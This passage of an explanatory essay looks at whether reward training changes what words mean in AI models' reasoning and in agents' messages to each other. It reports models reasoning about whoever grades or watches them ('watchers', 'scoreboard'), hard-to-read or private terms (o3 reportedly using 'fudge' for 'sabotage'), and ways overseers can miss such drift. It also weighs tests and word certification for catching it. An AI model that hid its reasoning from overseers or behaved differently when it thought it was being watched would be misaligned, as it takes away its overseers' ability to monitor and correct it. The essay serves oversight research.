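Wrong reasoning also does not prove that meanings have changed. A model that writes a wrong-looking argument and then a right answer may have worked out the answer in its internal states without using the argument. Its words would then have played no part in producing the answer, and would have no new meaning. To show a new meaning, researchers would have to edit the reasoning and find that the answer changed as that meaning predicts.

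### Three small models on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which had been trained only to predict text. They trained each one on school mathematics problems, five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning. They then cut off the models' reasoning at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and had three other small models predict the final answer from the partial reasoning alone, without the problem. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

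The last two columns of the table give the legibility of the reward-trained runs minus that of the supervised runs, summed over the cut-off points. A negative number means readers found the reward-trained reasoning harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
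| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then went on to invent and answer further questions. About two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and may have picked up new ways of writing with it. The gaps remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01). The explanation is plausible, but with only three models it is hard to rule out other differences between Qwen and the other two.

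In the last column, each run's readers were the other four runs of the same model trained with the same method. In Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained runs were less readable to each other than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that each reward-trained run developed its own way of writing. But the supervised runs had all imitated the same worked solutions, which would make them unusually easy for each other to read. The comparison therefore does not show that the reward-trained runs became less readable to each other during training.

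Legibility also depends on how a solution is laid out. One reward-trained Llama model began a problem about DVD sales by restating the number of customers, while its supervised counterpart started calculating at once. Both solutions are in ordinary English, but a reader who sees only the first part of each will find it easier to guess the answer from the supervised model's.

The models used the reasoning they wrote. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning about another problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run. But this doesn't show that any particular word had a new meaning.

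Sullivan and Koller's main example of changed reference is a problem about a man who adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 before a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", but correctly gave the cost of the grooming as $70 at the end. They say the model confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming, but the phrase might just be careless English for what the owner had to spend on the dog.

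A more interesting example from Gemma involves a problem in which Lily made 50 friends, Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they made together. The reward-trained model labelled 50 + 50 = 100 "Lily's total friends", then added 20 and got the right answer, 120. The sum works if 100 is the number the two girls would have made together if Amy had also made 50. So the model used the number correctly under a wrong label. As with "punk" for "child", showing that the label had a stable new use would take many repetitions, and Sullivan and Koller don't report how often it recurred.

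### "Marinade" and "illusions"

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who reported that the model's text was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

The best-known odd words come from OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes o3 repeating "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" ten times or more in the middle of a problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often saw "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning and could not determine what it meant.

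In November 2025, METR reported similar language in a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. While deciding whether to reuse old programs without testing them, the model wrote that some might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR examined 81 transcripts and found limited evidence that such language was less common than in GPT-5, but it drew no firm conclusions because the sample was small.

One reading is that these words have private meanings. 1a3orn describes how a model might start using a word in a slightly unusual sense because it helps, and then move further from English as training continues. "Code illusions" fits this reading fairly well, since a phrase like "hidden flaws" would make sense in its place.

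The other reading is that the words are an empty habit. Reward training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including accidental repetition that did not contribute to the success. 1a3orn suggests testing this by removing the words. Performance should fall sharply if they are part of the reasoning, and barely at all if they are a habit.

Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 experiment by Arun Jose in which removing illegible passages did considerably harm performance. Those passages were evidently useful, but they need not have meant anything. 1a3orn also suggests that filler helps a model break out of a repetitive line of thought, in which case removing it would hurt performance too. Performance may also have dropped because the edited text was unlike anything the model normally reads.

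Some words may have a stable function that English cannot express. *Xeno-Interpretability* points out that researchers could locate an internal state and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents.

An informal test with o3 seemed to support the empty-habit reading. A user scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words through a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 made the puzzle without commenting on them. When the user swapped in words such as "glitch" and "quantum", o3 remarked on the odd wording. But another user who repeated the second prompt got a much weaker reaction. A glitch-themed puzzle is also a more natural request than a disclaim-themed one, which may explain why o3 responded to those words. Both users saw only summaries of its reasoning. The test also covered only how o3 interprets these words in a request, which may differ from how it uses them in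 its own reasoning.

Asking the model what a word means doesn't help much either. GPT-5 once explained "marinade" as a requirement that must be built into a solution, but gave unrelated explanations when people asked again. In one set of o3's transcripts, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" were in the same phrase, which makes it hard to compile a word–thing table for it because it rarely appears in different contexts.

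The source of the oddness is also unclear. A researcher who worked on the o3 transcripts attributes the long runs of repetition mainly to safety training that came after the reward training for capabilities. Some observers think o3 is an outlier, because most other developers' models reason in fairly ordinary English. Others reply that those developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable, in which case it doesn't show what reward training does by itself. Developers seldom publish enough about their training to settle this.

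Reports on newer models are mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's Codex 5.3 were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones. A reader who doesn't know those languages may not follow the reasoning, but will notice the problem.

### Ordinary words that shift quietly

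A new use of "scoreboard" in a program's notes is easier to miss than an out-of-place word like "marinade". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe such a case in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They compared successive versions of o3 on five test scenarios, using a stretch of its reward training that came before any safety training.

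Early versions of the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later versions used these words more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model from outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this change in meaning, but they could find words like "illusions" by comparing word frequencies in the model's reasoning with those in ordinary web text.

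This is the best evidence so far that reward training can change what ordinary words refer to in a large model's reasoning, because it shows a trend over training in the same scenarios rather than isolated examples. But calling people who watch "watchers" is normal English. The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight as training went on, so some of the change may be in its subject matter, just as an agent that describes only baseball games uses "bat" in only one sense. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report testing whether later versions still use "scoreboard" for a real scoreboard. A change of subject explains "aggregator" less convincingly, because that is not a usual name for a grader.

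Their other example is a name whose meaning seems to have widened. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the test to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. They do not show how this use changed during training, so the model could have acquired it earlier.

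"Wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step, is the only word that has been given a controlled test of what it signals before and after reward training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, half with an arithmetic error added, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

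| Version | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reward training | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word became more common in both situations but kept its connection with errors, though Kou and colleagues had predicted it would lose it. If errors and correct beginnings are equally common, the share of "waits" that follow an error rises from 70% to 74%, a shift of only 0.04 on the word–thing distance used earlier.

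"Wait" also usually came from earlier training text rather than from reward training. Eighteen reward-training runs began with models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these runs, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Its later frequency depended on the training method. One method more than doubled it in OLMo-3, while another removed the word from a model that the researchers had taught to use it.

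These results come from mathematics problems and mostly from single training runs, so they don't show that other words are equally stable. They do show that frequent use of a word is poor evidence that it has a new meaning. Automated labeling can also get such trends wrong. During OLMo-3's reward training, the share of sentences revising an earlier step fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one language-model judge, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to human labels for the same sample.

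### Messages between language-model agents

Reasoning text is only indirect evidence about messages, because the same model writes and reads it, while two separately trained agents have to discover a new use of a word together. Today's language models start with a very strong tendency to use English words in their usual senses, so, as in the two-button game, a complete swap of "red" and "blue" seems unlikely to arise by chance.

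Many agents also share the parameters of a single model, which reads both human documents and messages from other agents. If the agents swapped the meanings of "red" and another word, the model would have to interpret "red" one way in a document and another way in a message. It could learn this, but less easily than in a game where "red" appears only in messages.

Neither argument rules out the kind of change that affected "swordman", where a misreading earned more reward. Words with loose or overlapping uses, like "aggregator", are probably more at risk than colour names, because a small shift in their meaning contradicts less of what the model has learned.

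Experiments that could settle this are now technically possible. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* describes training models with 4 and 8 billion parameters through self-play, meaning they learn by interacting with copies of themselves. An evaluator rewards a message according to how much its information raises the probability that the team's members should give to the correct option. If the evaluator interprets statements in their ordinary sense, a model that swapped one word for another would lose reward. The researchers then tested the models on seven new collaboration tasks, but success there would not rule out a swap, since copies of one model would share any private meaning.

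*GlossoGen* (2026) provides an environment for studying how language develops between language-model agents. In one scenario, a specialist knows how to treat an alien's symptoms but cannot act on the alien, so it must communicate with an observer in the field. The agents learn from the record of earlier interactions, so a code they develop this way would not count as semantic drift, just as the word changes on MoltBook do not.

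*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained agents to play a predator-prey game and taught them a simple language defined by people. After training, the researchers inserted their own messages saying that prey was to the north, south, east or west. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named, which they would not have done if they had swapped the meanings of "north" and "south". The effect was less clear for "west", because the agents already tended to move west without a message.

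These agents had learned the language directly, so it is not surprising that they followed it. We would learn more by running the same test on language models before and after training them together on task reward alone, especially if the test included words that the models could earn more reward by confusing.

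## What an overseer can learn from reading the messages

An overseer who suspects drift can insert test messages, as the predator-prey researchers did, but often has only the agents' own messages to go on. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. The overseer reads each word in its ordinary sense.
2. A message that contains a drifted word looks like any other message.
3. Nothing prompts the overseer to check it, so the overseer forms a false belief and holds it as confidently as a true one.
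4. If training had damaged the grammar instead, the overseer would have known that something was wrong.

If the argument is right, a fluency reward could leave an overseer worse off. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, the reward restored full stops and articles but hardly any nouns, so it removed signs that could have warned an overseer while much of the drift in meaning remained.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents who talk only to each other may adapt their language until human supervisors cannot understand it. Supervisors would know that they didn't understand such messages, but they would be more likely to miss a change in the meaning of a familiar word. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* cites a report that o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning.

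The nearest evidence on how people react to fluent but wrong text comes from machine translation. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation. For one group the fourth passage was ungrammatical, and for another it read well but had the wrong meaning. Trust fell sharply after the ungrammatical passage and much less after the misleading one, even though the human translation had revealed the mistake.

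*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) describes a larger study, in which 452 museum visitors made decisions based on translations from Spanish. Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed errors in fluency but not in meaning. Misleading translations led everyone except proficient Spanish speakers to make less accurate decisions. The type of error had no significant effect on how confident people felt.

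This supports the third step better than the fourth. Visitors who knew no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, which they could have spotted from the English alone. In the earlier study, half of the readers who had understood every other passage misunderstood the ungrammatical one, so broken grammar itself causes misunderstanding. The museum researchers also think that people relied on bad translations because they could not check them, rather than because they were sure of them. An overseer who cannot see what the agents see also has little way to check their messages.

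### Would a language model be a better reader?

People cannot read everything that large groups of agents write. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The volume made it hard to reconstruct what had happened. The overseer will therefore often be another language model. But a language model learns what words mean from human text, so it is likely to misread a word whose meaning has drifted the same way a person would.

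Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested this with familiar words that a document uses in a special sense. One contract defined "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. They showed GPT-5.6-terra the clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks and asked whether it covered a similar name that was not on the list. The model got this wrong without the definition and right with it. Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions about them without giving the definitions:

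| Type of word | GPT-6-astra's errors | DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Both models also coped better with words they had never seen, such as "floopy globber", than with familiar words whose meaning had changed, such as "push blue".

The usual ways of catching a model's mistakes did little to help. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek the same questions ten more times, the majority answer was still wrong on 65% of the questions about redefined words that it had first missed. Its stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about those words no better than chance. Another model would often have been wrong too, since DeepSeek made 78% of the errors that GPT-6-astra made, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were unrelated. Some of that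 overlap may come from questions that are hard for other reasons, and models drafted both the questions and the answer key. The new meanings also came from the researchers rather than from training.

Defining a word solves most of the problem, though in real contracts it fixed only about half of the errors. On a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a word's new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed that meaning 99.8% of the time. With the invented vocabularies, the true definitions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, while definitions DeepSeek wrote from its own general knowledge raised it only to 71%. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adds that a word's familiar meaning can keep interfering after a prompt redefines it, in ways that an ordinary accuracy test may miss.

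Unlike a term defined in a contract, a drifted word has no written definition. The overseer would have to work out its meaning by watching how the agents use it, which amounts to filling in the word–thing table.

A copy of the trained agents used as the overseer could interpret their code, but it would probably write its reports in that code too. A person who read "the agents are building swordmen" in such a report still wouldn't know whether they were.

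### What can give a drifted word away

Most words probably keep their meanings, so an overseer will usually read a single message correctly, but a longer log can still be likely to contain a drifted word. Suppose one in every 100 content words used has drifted, and each message contains five content words. About 95% of messages then contain no drifted word, but a log of 20 messages has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the overseer doesn't know where it is. Drift may also be concentrated in the words that matter most. "Swordman" seems to have shifted because misreading it won games, and misreading a word can win games only if the word affects what the agents do.

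Context can also help an overseer notice some changes in meaning, since a sentence like "blood is green" looks odd to any reader. But it doesn't help when the confused words fit the same sentences, as "swordman" and "spearman" do, or when messages are very short.

Even when a word looks out of place, the reader may not work out what it now means. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on 870 word pairs. They gave it a sentence in which one word of a pair replaced the other, such as "The letter eats crumbs", followed by a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". If the first sentence had been enough to establish that "letter" now meant a mouse, "letter" should have become a more likely completion. Instead, the probability of the ordinary word rose by about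 five percentage points, and that of the substitute barely changed. An explicit instruction to read one word as the other raised the substitute from 0% to 59%. The experiment did not test whether the model could detect the odd usage, so context might still have been enough for that, even though it did not establish the new meaning.

Repeated examples may not be enough either. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models saw examples with the labels for positive and negative reviews consistently swapped. They then gave the swapped label 51.6% of the time on one set of reviews and 52.6% on another, about the same as guessing.

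The best way to check whether a message still has its ordinary meaning is to compare it with the listener's action. If the listener pushes red after reading "push blue", anyone who sees both can tell that something is wrong, even though the pair earns the full reward. This check works only if the overseer can see the action, match it to the right message, and know what the message called for. An instruction to delete old records at the end of the month gives no evidence until then, and by then many other messages may have affected what the agent does. A message such as "this supplier is reliable" may never lead to an action that anyone can connect with it.

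An overseer learns much less from seeing only whether the agents succeeded. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), pairs of simple agents invented signals for a game with two states and two actions. The sender saw the state but not the receiver's action, the receiver saw the signal but not the state, and neither knew which action was right for which state. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs were earning the maximum reward, but in about half of the rounds the sender would have taken the opposite action to the receiver's if it had received its own signal.

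These agents had no human language to drift from, but the result shows that an overseer can learn little from agents' success about what a signal means to each of them. Adding a third agent exposed the problem, because the group then averaged only 80% of the maximum reward. When three agents had all played with one another from the start, they agreed on the meaning of signals in 98% of rounds, though only among themselves.

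### How many observations it takes

Suppose an overseer can pair each use of a word with the action that followed, and can judge whether the action was the one the word called for. Agents make mistakes, so the action is wrong 5% of the time after an ordinary word. After a word that has partly drifted, it is wrong 30% of the time. A wrong action is then 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely if the word has drifted, and a right one is 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 times as likely. If *k* out of *n* actions are wrong, the odds that the word has drifted are multiplied by

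$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.05}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^{n-k}$$

A drifted word produces three wrong actions in ten on average, and seeing that many multiplies the odds that the word has drifted by about 25. About ten paired observations are therefore typically enough for evidence of 20 to 1. But a drifted word produces three or more wrong actions in ten only 62% of the time, so the overseer may need more observations. With 30, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 in 92% of cases.

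If only one word in 100 has drifted, evidence favoring drift by 20 to 1 raises the probability from 1% to 17% that a particular word has drifted, and reaching 95% takes about 23 observations on average. An overseer who made ten observations of each of 1,000 ordinary words would expect 11 or 12 false alarms.

The size of the shift matters a great deal:

| Wrong actions after the drifted word | Observations needed for 20 to 1, on average |
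|---|---|
| 10% | 145 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 95% | 2 |

Anyone who could see the agents' actions would therefore notice a complete swap in meaning almost immediately, but could miss a slight shift for a long time.

Rare words take an overseer the longest to learn. In human text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Suppose the agents use 1,000 content words with frequencies that follow this pattern, each message contains ten of them, and the overseer can check the action for one message in ten.

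| Word's rank | Messages sent before the overseer has ten observations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 |
| 100 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 75,000 |

If the 1,200 agents had exchanged close to 70,000 messages when METR investigated them, that would be too few for the rarest word. The calculation also underestimates how many messages an overseer needs. An action usually follows from several words, so a wrong action does not show which word caused it, and repeated mistakes in similar situations are not independent evidence.

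### Certifying words before agents rely on them

Designers don't have to wait for a rare word to come up. The certification test in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* checks each term in advance:

1. Show two agents the same events, such as posts that a website has to moderate.
2. Ask each agent whether the term applies, and record the answers (yes, no or neutral) in a log that outsiders can check.
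3. Count how often one agent says yes and the other no, and calculate an upper limit on how often they would disagree in general.
4. Certify the term if this limit is below a threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough.
5. Have the agents use only certified terms for decisions on which they must agree.

The upper limit allows for the possibility that a small sample was lucky. If the agents agree on all *k* events for which both gave a definite answer, the limit at 95% confidence is

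$$u = \frac{z^2}{k+z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.645$$

The agents need at least 52 such events without contradiction to bring *u* below 5%. A term that rarely applies may fail just because there is too little data.

In simulations with six colour words and a threshold of 5%, the method worked as follows:

| Difference between the agents | Average number of words certified | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words |
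|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from random noise | 3.8 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One agent has drifted on some words | 2.6 | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Each agent has random meanings | 0.2 | 40.7% | 1.8% |

Disagreement fell by 72% when one agent had drifted on some words and by 96% when the agents had random meanings. The 96% drop is less impressive than it sounds, because no word passed certification in 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings. Certifying nothing was correct, but it left the agents in those runs with no words they could rely on.

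Certificates also go out of date. When the researchers introduced drift partway through a simulation, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Regular retesting removed the drifted word and brought disagreement back to about 2%.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a three-billion-parameter language model to apply six moderation terms differently. "Benign" and "sensitive" passed the test, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" did not. Using only the two terms that passed reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. But a moderation system can hardly do without "harmful" and "escalate". The 2.6% figure also comes from at most 100 pairs of answers.

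None of these tests involves people, so two agents that share a drifted meaning would still certify the term. The proposed way to restore a failed term is for the agent with less definite answers to adopt the other's meaning. This could even spread drift, because the adopted meaning may be the drifted one. Using human answers as the reference would prevent this, but people would have to label at least 52 events for each term.

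The test also covers only single terms. Agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". Labelling an event doesn't show how an agent responds to an order, either. The listener in the strategy game might have recognised a swordman but still built a spearman when told to build a swordman, so designers would need to test its actions too.

### Predicting how a receiver will read a message

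Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, estimate the chance that a message will mislead a particular reader before anyone sends it. If *z*\* is the task the sender has in mind and *Z_R* is the task that receiver *R* thinks message *m* describes, the risk is

$$P(Z_R \neq z^* \mid m, R)$$

(The full definition also takes into account the context and different descriptions of the same task.)

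To measure this risk, Yang and colleagues gave 6,629 factual questions to five language models. For each question, a model chose among a description of the intended task, a description of a similar but different task (such as naming a category instead of a particular person or thing), and "none of these". Each model made this choice six times, with different wording and the options in a different order. It also answered the question in a separate run, so the researchers could distinguish misunderstanding the task from failing to do it. They then trained a predictor to estimate the risk from the message and the identity of the receiver.

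The models chose the wrong task between 1.7% and 10.7% of the time. Much of the 10.7% came from one model's tendency to avoid the last option. It was wrong 24.5% of the time when the correct description came last and 3.8% otherwise. Of the misread questions, 32% still led to an answer that passed the automatic check, which is further evidence that passing is a poor test of understanding. When given one misread and one correctly read question for the same receiver, the predictor assigned the higher risk to the misread one about 73% of the time.

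The predictions also helped a model rewrite the questions. Misreading fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, mostly because the new versions specified the kind of answer needed, which helped all five receivers.

This method compares each receiver with a fixed intended task rather than with another agent, so it comes closer to testing for ordinary meanings. But no human readers took part, and the experiment did not test how a speaker uses words because every message came from the same template.

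For jointly trained agents, a low risk would show only that the listener understands what the speaker intends, which is also true of a reversed pair.

Written answer options could hide a swap in word meanings even when the listener is tested alone. A listener that has swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue" everywhere would still match "push blue" to the option "press the blue button", because the swap affects both the message and the option. The test would have to use pictures or actual buttons as options to catch the swap.

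Designers could use the same method to measure how well an overseer understands the agents by treating the overseer as another listener. They would take the intended task from what the speaker saw, show the message to both the listener and the overseer, and have each choose a button. If the listener did much better, the overseer would know not to rely on the ordinary meaning of the messages.
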